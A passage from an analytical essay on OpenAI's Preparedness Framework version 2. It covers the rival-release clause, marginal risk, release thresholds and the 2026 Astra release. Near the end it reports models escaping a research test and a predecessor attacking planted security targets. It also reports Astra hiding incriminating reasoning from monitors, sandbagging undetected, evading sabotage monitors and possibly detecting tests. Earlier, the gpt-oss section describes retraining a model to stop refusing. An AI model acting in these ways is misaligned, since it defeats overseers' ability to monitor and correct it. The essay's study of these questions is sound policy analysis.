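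Section 4.2 can also be read more narrowly. Section 4.3 deals specifically with careless rivals, so perhaps any loosening because of them must meet section 4.3's conditions, and section 4.2 only tells the advisory group to consider the wider situation. This is probably the better reading, because the conditions would otherwise be easy to avoid. But OpenAI did not say so explicitly, and in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex it chose the less demanding reading of another ambiguous passage. Outsiders would have trouble telling which reading of section 4.2 OpenAI had used, since it may redact or summarize what it publishes about its safeguards.

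Considering the baseline could also make OpenAI stricter. If every other developer had strong protections, a weakly protected OpenAI model would be the obvious choice for anyone planning an attack, and almost none of the resulting harm would have happened without it.

### How much harm looser safeguards add

The argument for both provisions depends on marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what already exists, and it works only in some cases.

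Suppose 1,000 people a year try to get an AI model's help with a biological attack. OpenAI's strict safeguards stop 90% of them, and looser ones would stop 70%. A rival has released an equally capable model with no safeguards. Some of the 1,000 would switch to that model if OpenAI's refused. The rest would not, perhaps because they have never heard of it or lack the equipment to run it.

| People who get help | If 900 would switch | If 100 would switch |
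| --- | --- | --- |
| With OpenAI's strict safeguards | 900 + 10 = 910 | 100 + 90 = 190 |
| With the looser safeguards | 900 + 30 = 930 | 100 + 270 = 370 |
| Increase | 20 (about 2%) | 180 (about 95%) |

The people who would switch get help either way, so OpenAI's safeguards affect only those who wouldn't. Looser safeguards add little to the number of people who get help if nearly everyone would switch, but almost double it if few would.

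Most rivals have some safeguards, which weakens the argument for loosening. Let N be the number of people who try, s the share who would switch, q the share of those switching who would succeed with the rival's model, and d the increase in the share who get past OpenAI's safeguards. For a person who would not switch, looser safeguards raise the chance of getting help by d. For one who would, they matter only when the rival's model would have refused, so the increase is d × (1 − q). Averaging over both groups gives

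extra people helped = N × d × (1 − s × q)

With N = 1,000, d = 0.2, s = 0.9 and q = 1, the result is 20, as in the table. If the rival stopped half of all attempts, q would be 0.5 and the result would be 110. A competitor has to be very careless before its release makes much of OpenAI's protection pointless. (The formula assumes that getting past one model's safeguards doesn't make a person more likely to get past the other's. In reality, a skilled attacker might defeat both.)

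OpenAI could roughly estimate q by testing the rival's model. The share who would switch is much harder to estimate, because OpenAI can see which users it bans but usually not where they go next. The example also assumes that the two models are equally capable. If OpenAI's is better, someone who moves to the rival's gets worse help, so the safeguards on OpenAI's model still prevent some harm that the formula leaves out.

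Twenty extra people is an increase of only about 2% in the first case, but one successful attack could cause the thousands of casualties that OpenAI defines as severe harm. The condition does not specify whether OpenAI should judge a "meaningful" increase by the percentage or by the number of people. If OpenAI used the percentage, the condition would be easier to meet the more dangerous the world already was.

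### How two developers could drift down together

A rule that considers only marginal risk can let risk build up even if everyone follows it honestly. For example, two developers might each have safeguards that stop 90% of misuse and a rule that allows them to go slightly below a rival if doing so adds no meaningful risk. If one releases a model whose safeguards stop 88%, the other could respond with 86%, the first with 84%, and so on. After ten steps, the latest model's safeguards would stop only 70%, and the share of misuse that gets through would have tripled, from 10% to 30%. Each developer could call its own steps trivial because each went only two points below its rival.

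OpenAI included the comparison with the rival's safeguards to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety". In this example, the condition would stop the drift after one short step. The second developer could go no lower than just above 88%, and the first could not use the rule at all, because it would have to remain more protective than the second.

But real safeguards do not have a single score. One developer may train its model to refuse more requests, while the other watches accounts more closely. Each could sincerely consider its own system more protective and then relax part of it. A stricter rule would require OpenAI to keep every protection the rival has, add at least one more, and have an independent assessor confirm the comparison. Version 2 does require OpenAI to share information supporting its claim that its safeguards are more protective, which could help if it shares enough.

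The condition also ties OpenAI's minimum safeguards to those of whichever developer behaved worst. If a new company released a dangerous model with almost no protections, OpenAI could satisfy the comparison with very weak safeguards. The main remaining restraint would then be the assessment of overall risk, which also becomes easier to satisfy as unprotected models spread, since more people have an alternative and s × q approaches 1.

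### The gpt-oss study

OpenAI applied marginal-risk reasoning when it released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, on 5 August 2025. Anyone can download an open-weight model and retrain it, and the developer cannot monitor its use or take it back. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) therefore examines whether an attacker could retrain the larger model to reach High capability in biology or cybersecurity, and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

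To answer them, OpenAI's researchers acted as the attacker. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) first rewarded the model for answering unsafe requests until it almost never refused. They then trained one version to do biology research with a web browser, using data that included material from human experts, and another on 264 hacking puzzles. They assumed an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget of more than a million dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch.

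In biology, the retrained model beat OpenAI's o3 by one point on one of the company's tests and did worse on the others. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High. The retrained model was generally the strongest of the open models compared, including DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, but at least one of these came close on most tests. SecureBio, a nonprofit that OpenAI hired to test the model, found it three to five points ahead of DeepSeek's model on average.

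The cybersecurity training achieved little. The model stayed three percentage points behind o3 on professional-level puzzles, and every model scored zero in simulated network attacks without hints. The researchers attributed most of the failures to general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up on promising approaches too soon. They estimated that an attacker would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three-quarters of the professional set, which might be feasible offline but would attract attention on a live system.

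The Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model had not reached High even after retraining. OpenAI also judged that the release would not significantly advance the frontier for open models.

The comparison was cautious in that it probably overestimated how much gpt-oss added, because the researchers retrained their own model but not its competitors. OpenAI also consulted METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang about the method. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they had marked as urgent.

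However, OpenAI's second answer depended heavily on timing. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek's model. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out partway through the work, and OpenAI found them advanced enough that gpt-oss no longer stood out. SecureBio had finished its analysis before those releases. Two competitors released within a few months made gpt-oss look less risky, although gpt-oss itself was no safer.

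Wallace and colleagues warned developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk, because a series of open releases could gradually push the frontier to High or Critical "even without any clear step change improvements". This is the same kind of drift as in the example of the two developers, except that it comes from rising capabilities instead of falling safeguards. Version 2 partially protects against it by requiring safeguards for any model that reaches High, whatever else is on the market, but Section 4.3 is the exception to that requirement.

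OpenAI did not use the exception to release gpt-oss. It had judged the model to be below High, so there were no High safeguards to adjust. It also defended its later, more dangerous models on other grounds, citing its reading of the misalignment requirement for GPT-5.3-Codex and the strength of the safeguards for Astra. A lack of announcements under section 4.3 would not prove that rivals' models had never influenced a decision, because section 4.2 doesn't require an announcement.

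### Objections and replies

Most of the public criticism in April 2025 responded to the one-sentence summary in OpenAI's announcement. Gary Marcus told Goldman and Kahn that OpenAI was signaling that "none of what they say about AI safety is carved in stone". Max Tegmark complained more broadly that companies were racing to build systems they could not control while admitting that the risks were massive. In the quotes Goldman and Kahn published, neither discussed the clause's conditions.

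Marcus is right that the commitment can change, but it already could, since OpenAI can revise its whole framework whenever it likes and had just done so. A company that expects this kind of pressure is arguably more honest if it states in advance what it would do, and the conditions make the exception harder to use than a quiet rewrite. However, OpenAI could still choose the rewrite if the conditions became inconvenient.

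The clause might also discourage reckless releases. A company that skips safeguards to get ahead gains less if its competitors can respond, and a public acknowledgement by OpenAI would draw attention to that company's conduct. The deterrent would be stronger if OpenAI had to name the other developer and explain how its conduct had changed the risk. Otherwise, the public might learn little more than that OpenAI had lowered its standards and blamed another developer.

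Another objection is that OpenAI would feel the most pressure to relax its safeguards when a competitor is winning customers with a less restrictive model, whether or not that model is dangerous. To use the clause, OpenAI itself would have to decide under that pressure that the rival's model was High, that its safeguards were not comparable, and that loosening OpenAI's own would add no meaningful risk. Each is a judgment call, and wrongly reaching any of these conclusions would favor OpenAI's business. The obvious remedy is to have someone else make the judgments, but version 2 doesn't require this.

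A competitor's bad behavior doesn't by itself give OpenAI a reason to copy it. Strict safeguards may be worth keeping even if they prevent only a small share of the world's total harm. The conditions limit the harm OpenAI may add but do not require it to show that anyone benefits from the adjustment.

### An older provision at Anthropic

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as revised on 15 October 2024, already allowed the company to lower its required safeguards in a similar situation. *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) called the revision "a more flexible and nuanced approach", while reaffirming that the company would not train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

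OpenAI knew of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, since a footnote to version 2 credits and links to it. The linked edition normally allowed Anthropic to deploy a model only if it was far enough below the danger thresholds, or if it had crossed one and Anthropic had put the stricter safeguards in place. An allowance for careless competitors is an exception to this kind of rule, and version 2 has the same basic structure. OpenAI did not credit anyone for the clause itself, so copying is likely but unproven.

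A leading developer already wanted this kind of exception in mid-October 2024. The presidential election was then three weeks away, Biden's order on AI was still in force, and DeepSeek had not yet released R1, the model whose release most alarmed American companies about Chinese competition. Neither the federal government's retreat from regulating AI nor R1's release was therefore necessary for such a clause, although either could have made OpenAI more eager to adopt one.

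The precedent is stronger evidence against government retreat as a cause than against rivalry. AI companies were competing intensely well before R1, and a provision about competitors is a natural response to that. Government policy is a more distant cause. OpenAI would have less reason to worry about careless rivals if a regulator required the same safeguards of every developer, but the United States had no such requirement in 2024 either.

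Anthropic has since given the subject more prominence. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective 24 February, opens with industry-wide safety recommendations and has an appendix titled "Commitments Related to Competitors". Version 3.4, effective 8 July, keeps both.

### OpenAI's call for shared limits

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a different answer to careless rivals. It asked all frontier developers to accept the same limits, rather than reserving the right to relax its own safeguards. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a way to measure those limits on 22 November. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, followed on 30 November with OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

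They proposed two principles, which *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026) quotes in full. There should be "evolving limits" on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, and a developer should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

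In 2026, OpenAI argued that the rules had to be shared so that cautious developers would not fall behind. It cited its own pause in training that September, which it said had come "at a real competitive cost". This is much more direct than anything in version 2, where OpenAI justified section 4.3 only in terms of risk, writing in 2025 that careless rivals would make its safeguards less effective.

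Pachocki proposes measuring perplexity, a model's uncertainty about the next fragment of a text, before the later stages of training. A lower score means better prediction. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) gives OpenAI's results as a loss, the logarithm of perplexity. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 (e^0.99) to about 2.1 (e^0.76), equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among 2.1 equally likely fragments instead of 2.7.

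OpenAI took these measurements on its own private code, which it had kept out of the training data. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December that different developers' scores therefore cannot be compared, because each uses its own codebase. The comparison in section 4.3 has much the same weakness, since OpenAI cannot show that it is more protective than a rival without a scale that both accept.

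Kaplan also objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index because of differences in later training. Kaplan argued that if developers limited only the first stage of training, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". In the post, Kaplan also raised the idea of placing outside evaluators inside the companies, which was not in either of OpenAI's essays.

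Without outside checks, the proposal is about as hard to enforce as the clause. Constantin noted that OpenAI did not specify where the first limit should be, who would verify compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes, who writes about online learning, thought the two principles amounted to no limits at all. That goes too far, since a requirement to demonstrate safeguards could delay a developer for a long time, but Downes has a point if the same developer decides when it has met the requirement.

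OpenAI did take one step against its own competitive interest to support its proposal. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the scores would give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but considered shared safety measures more urgent. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thanked the company for accepting that disadvantage and called the metric a good candidate, but said developers needed several others too.

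If developers agreed on shared limits and outsiders verified compliance, OpenAI would have less use for section 4.3. Careless releases should become rarer, and evaluators with access inside each company could confirm a careless release far more reliably than OpenAI could from outside. Until then, OpenAI can consistently ask every developer to observe a limit while keeping an exception in case one does not.

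### Rivalry with a borrowed design

Rivalry is the best explanation for this change. Only a competitor's behavior triggers the clause, which lets OpenAI drop safeguards that a rival has abandoned. OpenAI's statements in 2026 strengthen this explanation because they show that its leaders regard acting alone as a commercial sacrifice. But those statements came nineteen months after version 2 and followed a voluntary pause by OpenAI, so they are better evidence of how OpenAI came to see competition than of what its staff were thinking when they drafted the clause.

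The clause's design came from internal rethinking, in which OpenAI learned from Anthropic. Anthropic had published its own provision six months earlier, and OpenAI borrowed openly from the same policy elsewhere. The reasoning about marginal risk also has merit, as the example with 900 people switching shows, and OpenAI applied it in detail to gpt-oss. OpenAI could have left out the conditions if it had cared only about keeping up with rivals.

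Section 4.2 makes that defense less convincing. OpenAI set careful conditions on the exception that was certain to attract attention, but none on a routine consideration that could have the same effect. This may be an oversight, since an advisory group would lack relevant information if it ignored other developers' models. Even so, the routine consideration is the more useful of the two provisions to a company under competitive pressure.

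The September 2026 pause is the best evidence against the simple rivalry explanation, that OpenAI always relaxes when its competitors do. OpenAI stopped work on its most capable models without an agreement binding its competitors. Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), published a few days before the pause, reported Altman's view that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast the company moves. But the pause followed a failure of OpenAI's own containment. Section 4.3 covers a harder case, in which OpenAI's safeguards are working, a competitor has released a similar model without such safeguards, and customers are starting to leave.

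## Two risk levels replace four, and a new bar for release

The rival-release clause matters only when another developer behaves carelessly, but version 2 also changed the ordinary bar for all other releases. Under the Beta version, OpenAI could release a model only if it scored Medium or lower with its protections in place. Under version 2, it can release a High model once its leadership accepts that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI had a good reason to change how it measured protections, but it also dropped its only written description of how much danger could remain with them in place.

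### Two scores for every model

Under the Beta version, OpenAI planned to score each model first without safeguards, trying to make it as dangerous as possible with tailored prompts and versions trained for a particular kind of misuse. It would then rerun the tests with safeguards in place, again looking for the worst case it knew of.

If a model's score before protections reached High, or OpenAI forecast that it would, OpenAI had to harden its systems against theft of the model, for example by limiting access to a short list of named people. The score after protections determined whether OpenAI could release the model. If that score was above High, OpenAI could continue development only to make the model safer.

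In biology, a Medium model could help experts create a known threat. A High model could help someone who had taken an introductory undergraduate course do the same. OpenAI could release a High model only if safeguards prevented it from helping anyone but experts do this. The standard was demanding, but outsiders could understand it and in principle test it, by giving biology students the protected model and seeing how far they got.

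### Why OpenAI called the second test flawed

OpenAI called re-running capability tests on the protected model "flawed" but didn't explain why. The likely flaw is that these tests measure how a model responds to questions, while many safeguards are outside the model.

A model's score on a test of dangerous knowledge can overstate a fragile protection and miss a sturdier one. For example, a model might answer 80 of 100 dangerous biology questions correctly, then only five after OpenAI trains it to refuse. It still has the knowledge, so a user who finds a way around the refusals (a jailbreak) can get the other 75 answers. If OpenAI instead skips the refusal training and gives the model only to vetted laboratories, whose use it monitors, the score stays at 80 even though few dangerous people can reach the model.

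The Beta version partly dealt with jailbreaks, since testers looking for the worst case should have tried to get around the model's refusals. But OpenAI also suggested lowering a model's risk to Medium by restricting access to trusted parties. Rerunning the same tests could not have detected that reduction, so they were a poor way to check whether a model met the rule.

### From Capabilities Report to release

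Version 2 avoids this mismatch by judging ability in the Capabilities Report and protection in the Safeguards Report.

OpenAI's biology tests cover every stage of making a weapon, from the first idea to releasing it. They test skills such as troubleshooting laboratory work and using other tools, for instance to order materials online. Staff send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, with notes on anything that affects how to interpret them, and the group judges whether the model is High.

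Staff then list the plausible ways in which the model could contribute to an attack after release. For each one they choose safeguards, a way to measure how well each safeguard works, and a level of effectiveness it has to reach. Against malicious users, OpenAI can make any of these arguments:

- **Robustness.** Users cannot get the dangerous help out of the model. OpenAI might measure how much effort expert testers need to break the refusals, or offer the public rewards for jailbreaks.
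- **Usage monitoring.** OpenAI catches misuse before it causes too much harm. The evidence might be detection rates, or how quickly staff respond to alerts and patch known jailbreaks.
- **Trust-based access.** The people who have access won't misuse it. OpenAI might verify identities and limit the most dangerous abilities to customers it trusts.

The Safeguards Report should also estimate the remaining risk and describe any notable limitations of the evidence. The advisory group can then recommend release if it is confident that the safeguards are sufficient, ask for more evidence about how well they work, or find them insufficient and recommend stronger safeguards or a more restricted release.

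The advisory group is supposed to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible". The Beta version used the same phrase but added that a pause might be necessary as a last resort. Version 2 omits that remark from the group's instructions and keeps a duty to halt only for Critical models.

In announcing version 2, OpenAI described the Capabilities Report as the old scorecard under a new name, so it probably took more from Anthropic's policy for the Safeguards Report. Zvi Mowshowitz also pointed out in his post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that each danger now has its own list of safeguards, as in Anthropic's policy.

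### How much risk can remain

Mowshowitz called the new release rule a "rather large retreat on the commitments" but also "not a functional change", and both descriptions are partly right. In both versions, OpenAI responds to a model rated High by adding safeguards and then releasing it. The Beta version didn't specify how those safeguards would work, so readers could hope that OpenAI would remove the dangerous ability from the model. Version 2 made clear that the ability could stay.

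The retreat is in what OpenAI has to show. The first version defined Medium risk in each category, but version 2 does not define "sufficiently minimize." OpenAI sets a level of effectiveness for each safeguard case by case and has not promised to publish those levels. An outsider could once have argued that a model with safeguards was still High risk under OpenAI's own definitions, but under version 2 can argue only that the advisory group should have been less confident.

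The new definition of severe harm lowers the bar a little further. It requires thousands of casualties, while the Beta version referred to "many individuals", which could have meant a few dozen. Since the safeguards only have to minimize the risk of severe harm, OpenAI could in principle call them sufficient even if they left a real chance of an attack that killed 300 people.

OpenAI explained in version 2 that it set a high bar so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers smaller harms. A high bar makes sense for choosing which dangers to track, because a low one would include almost all of them. It is less convincing as a test of whether protections are good enough. The practical difference may be small, though, since refusals and monitoring that stop a large attack would often stop a small one too.

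### What the lower levels were for

OpenAI said it removed the Low and Medium levels because they had played no operational part in its work. That was true in practice, since OpenAI had not yet had a High model and treated Low and Medium models the same way, allowing the release of both. Mowshowitz acknowledged that any decent model would by then be at least Medium.

On paper, however, OpenAI could release only models rated Medium or lower. This limit had never constrained OpenAI because no model had yet scored High, even before protections. OpenAI removed the limit in version 2, shortly before it expected the limit to matter. It wrote in the same document that its models would "soon" be able to create meaningful risk of severe harm.

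The lower levels could also have given early warning. In the Beta version, OpenAI argued that grading risks would help it "get in front of escalating threats", since some protections, such as better security, take a long time to build. Mowshowitz valued the levels because they let people compare models and ask how dangerous a Medium model was. With only High and Critical left, a harmless model gets the same rating as one just short of High.

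OpenAI kept some early warning. Version 2 commits OpenAI to start work on safeguards when a model appears likely to cross a threshold, even before a formal decision. In June 2025, OpenAI announced that its models were approaching the High level in biology and described how it was preparing. Specialists can also follow the test scores in system cards. But OpenAI now decides when to give a warning, whereas under the Beta version a rise from Low to Medium would have appeared on the scorecard. Dropping Low probably did no harm, but Medium was worth keeping, if only to define how much remaining risk is acceptable.

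### Which thresholds became stricter

A threshold that is easier to reach is stricter on OpenAI, because weaker models trigger its duties. Comparing the wording in biology and cybersecurity clause by clause gives a mixed result:

| Threshold | Beta version | Version 2 | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biology, High: help for people with basic training | Meaningfully better help with creating a threat | Meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021 | Probably easier to reach (stricter) |
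| Biology, High: new threats | An expert could develop a novel threat | Removed | Harder to reach (looser) |
| Biology, Critical: known threats | Anyone at all could create one | Removed | Harder to reach (looser) |
| Biology, Critical: new threats | An expert could develop a highly dangerous one | The same | Unchanged |
| Biology, Critical: automation | With suitable equipment, the model could produce a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threat by itself | The same, but only for biological threats | Harder to reach (looser) |
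| Cybersecurity, High: finding flaws | High-value exploits against hardened targets | Automated discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant" flaws | Easier to reach (stricter) |
| Cybersecurity, High: attacks | Whole operations using high-value exploits, given a detailed strategy | Whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets | Probably easier to reach (stricter) |
| Cybersecurity, Critical: zero-days | Across all software projects | In many hardened, critical systems | Easier to reach (stricter) |
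| Cybersecurity, Critical: novel attacks | Given only a general goal | The same | Unchanged |

The 2021 baseline is an improvement. If OpenAI compared each model with whatever was already available, every new model would seem to add little to the one before, and the risk could rise without any single model crossing the threshold. The fixed baseline also excludes rivals' chatbots when OpenAI rates a model, although OpenAI may still consider them when it judges safeguards.

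The most important loosening concerns a model that would let a complete beginner create a known biological weapon. Under the Beta version, that model was Critical, and OpenAI could not have kept developing it without reducing the risk. Under version 2, it is only High, so OpenAI may release it with sufficient safeguards. The rating changed because OpenAI now reserves Critical for new kinds of danger. But a known weapon available to vastly more people could easily kill more than a new one available to a few experts.

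Mowshowitz judged that OpenAI had strengthened the biology thresholds and left those for cybersecurity "essentially unchanged". If he meant that the biology thresholds had become stricter, the framework's wording suggests nearly the opposite. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* expressed moderate worry about the new thresholds, especially for cybersecurity. An early post on the Beta version, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, had hoped for lower thresholds in the final version, and OpenAI partly met that hope for cybersecurity.

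### The first High models

OpenAI soon applied the new bar. By February 2026 it was treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High in both biology and cybersecurity, and it later rated GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, High in cybersecurity.

OpenAI says it strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch. These safeguards combine refusals, automated classifiers that look for dangerous requests, and later investigation of suspicious accounts. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that inspect the model's internal activity and used automated attackers to find jailbreaks that work on many different requests.

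OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity without waiting for proof, and the new release rule makes such caution easier. Under the Beta version, a High rating would have blocked a release until OpenAI could show that the model was Medium with safeguards in place, so staff would have been under pressure to find that a borderline model was not High. Under version 2, a High rating leads to more safeguards instead of a blocked launch, so staff have less reason to resist it. This is one of the better arguments for version 2, although it holds only if the safeguards are good.

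### Astra and the duty to halt

Version 2 sets a stricter rule at the Critical level, requiring OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Astra was the first model to test that rule, a few weeks after the Hugging Face breach of July 2026, which did not involve Astra.

| Date (2026) | What OpenAI did |
| --- | --- |
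| After the July incident | Paused research runs in which models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then let them resume case by case; separately paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks |
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, and paused Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements |
| 18 August | Disclosed the two-week pause, kept its largest planned training run on hold and promised to revise the framework |
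| 28 August | Restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra |
| 1 September | Confirmed that Astra was Critical |
| 3 September | Released it as GPT-6 Astra |

It is hard to tell how much of the slowdown the framework caused. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slower development as required by the framework. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the framework committed OpenAI to a pause at Critical, and called the two-week pause the first time the company had paused parts of its development over safety. But in a 1 September post, OpenAI presented the pause as a response to the Hugging Face incident, meant to harden its training systems. In August, it had told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction" to that incident alone.

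The pause was also partial. It covered reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release and put the largest planned run on hold, but smaller-scale training continued. Even so, OpenAI said the measures caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". It moved safety and alignment work to more secure systems first, and on 18 August a significant number of Astra workloads had still not been moved.

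### Did OpenAI specify a Critical standard first?

Version 2 gives security controls and example safeguards for High models, but neither for Critical ones. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. Astra reached that level before the update, so OpenAI had to write the requirements when it already had the model.

OpenAI says that it did write them, and that it paused any work that did not meet them until it did. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists encryption of the model's saved versions, tighter access, monitoring whenever the model uses tools, and alignment tests that a version must pass before staff can use it. In the 1 September post, OpenAI added that safeguards at this level must protect against both malicious users and harmful actions the model takes by itself.

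The dates support this account for the largest run, which OpenAI restarted after setting new requirements for it, but less well for the first weeks of August. On 7 August, OpenAI was still "implementing stricter security controls" and paused only the Astra work that fell short of them. On 18 August, it described security requirements that it had "defined and started implementing". Some Astra work apparently continued between those dates. Version 2 requires OpenAI to halt development until the standard exists, and makes no exception for work that meets a standard still in progress.

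OpenAI could make two reasonable replies, but together they make the duty to halt rather weak. The first is that Astra was not officially Critical until later. Strictly, the duty applies only to a model that has reached that level, while a model that OpenAI merely expects to reach it needs extra safeguards. The second is that "specified" requires only a written standard, which OpenAI may well have had internally by 7 August. On these readings, OpenAI can keep developing a model until it is sure of the rating, and by then it can have written a standard of its own choosing. OpenAI has described the new controls across several posts, but it does not seem to have published them as a single Critical standard or explained why they are enough.

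Mowshowitz anticipated much of this soon after version 2 came out. He knew of no safeguards that would plausibly be adequate for Critical models and asked OpenAI to say so if it agreed. He also warned that a pause has to come before a model reaches Critical. The Beta version gave an example of such a pause, in which staff forecast that a model will become Critical in cybersecurity within six months and OpenAI stops training it until protections are ready.

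OpenAI learned of the danger from Astra through evaluations over "the past few days", when the model already existed. It had also misjudged the models in the July incident. Constantin reported that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated its abilities. A rule that requires OpenAI to recognize a dangerous model in time depends on the accuracy of the company's forecasts, as did the Beta version's.

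The lower Critical threshold may have helped Astra qualify as Critical. Besides the browser and operating-system exploits, OpenAI's published evidence includes two new flaws that Astra found and used during a test on V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. None of this comes close to finding flaws in all software projects, as the Beta version required. Astra might still have qualified by planning and carrying out novel attacks, since that part of the definition didn't change. But OpenAI could more easily have argued under the old wording that Astra was only High.

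### The case for releasing Astra

OpenAI's case for release follows the outline of a Safeguards Report. For robustness, OpenAI trained the model to refuse. For monitoring, it uses classifiers that can follow a user across several conversations. For trust-based access, it limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers at first and planned to include more defenders later.

OpenAI did not say what refusal rate Astra had needed to reach in the jailbreak tests. The 91.5% it achieved also leaves room for an attacker who tries more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts would be

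1 − 0.915^10 ≈ 59%

Attempts are not fully independent, since a model that refuses one version of a request will often refuse the next. OpenAI also measured the model without the other safeguards. If a classifier caught 95% (an invented figure) of the requests that the model failed to refuse, only about 0.4% of attempts would succeed, and ten attempts would give about a 4% chance of at least one success. This example shows why assessing each safeguard is better than retesting the model alone, but the result depends heavily on the other safeguards, for which OpenAI gave no comparable figure.

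Astra is the clearest case in which the change of rules could have affected a release. Under the Beta version, OpenAI would have had to show that Astra with its safeguards in place was at most Medium risk, meaning that it only made skilled attackers more productive. If testers had found even one reliable jailbreak, the worst-case score would probably have been much higher, and OpenAI might have had to limit the model to trusted users or weaken its abilities.

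The risk that Astra itself will take harmful actions is harder to assess. OpenAI used the hardest hacking tasks from the evaluation involved in the July incident and set up tempting targets in the surrounding security systems to see whether a model would attack them instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of the tests and Astra in none, although neither model had its cyber safeguards. Astra also drew about half as many flags for serious misbehavior in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

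Other results were worse. OpenAI reported that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling its written reasoning, which the monitors read, and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade monitoring, the model could underperform in tests without detection and sometimes got past the internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI treats the model's alignment as its main protection and monitoring as the backup, so less reliable monitoring makes the alignment tests more important. Six days after the release, OpenAI added to the system card that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability in every setting, and that readers should consider signs that the model detects when it is being tested.

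By publishing these weaknesses, OpenAI gave outsiders much of what a Safeguards Report should contain. It did not explain how the advisory group had weighed them, or what result would have led the group to recommend against release. The 27 days between the first warning and the release were enough to build and test many protections, but only OpenAI can apply the standard for whether they were enough to "sufficiently minimize" a Critical risk.

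### The planned rewrite

The July incident exposed a gap in version 2. For models below the Critical level, most of its safeguards apply when OpenAI releases a model or deploys it widely among staff. Before that, during research, a High model mainly needs protection against theft. OpenAI said on 1 September that the safeguards it then used in its products would have prevented the incident. But the models that escaped were in a research test, where those safeguards did not apply.

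When OpenAI extended its monitoring after the incident, it aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff were expected to pause the work if they could not establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was false. A model that can break out of a browser could do a lot in an hour. At Astra's release, OpenAI described monitors that could stop suspicious activity automatically.

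It was unclear who would lead the promised revision of the framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team at the end of July. OpenAI denied it. In late September, OpenAI was still working on its rules for training, and another containment failure that month led to another pause.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a successor to version 2 by 6 December 2026. Its *Safety* news page for 7 October to 9 November lists a new Model Spec, several system card updates and a tool for stopping AI workloads, but no new framework. On 18 November, OpenAI described its safeguards for research, internal use and release in a separate post. Version 2 requires a review at least once a year but not a new edition, so the lack of one doesn't break that rule. It does mean that OpenAI's strongest models have depended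 since at least August on requirements outside its main safety policy.

### Why OpenAI changed the bar

Internal rethinking explains the new method of checking safeguards. OpenAI identified a specific fault in the old method, and Anthropic had already published a better design. Rethinking also fits the stricter cybersecurity thresholds, because rivalry gave OpenAI no reason to make it easier for its own models to qualify as dangerous.

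The timing of the lower release bar makes it more suspicious. OpenAI removed the Medium ceiling just as it expected its models to reach High, and two months later it announced that they were getting close to High in biology. Keeping the ceiling could have forced OpenAI to hold back or weaken products while Anthropic released models under a more flexible rule. But a company about to use a rule for the first time also has the best reason to check whether it works, so the timing fits both a commercial motive and a genuine review of the rule.

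OpenAI could have fixed the test and kept the ceiling on risk. For example, it could have allowed a release only if all the safeguards together left a novice with no more help than a Medium model would give. That rule would have counted monitoring and restricted access while still defining the acceptable risk. Commercial pressure is a plausible reason it didn't, though OpenAI may have just copied Anthropic's approach, which also had no such limit.

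The government's retreat from regulation explains little of this, since Biden's order had set no limit on releases that Trump could remove. In August 2026, a White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay. But by then California's SB 53 required OpenAI to follow its own framework, which gave the duty to halt more legal weight than it had when OpenAI wrote it.

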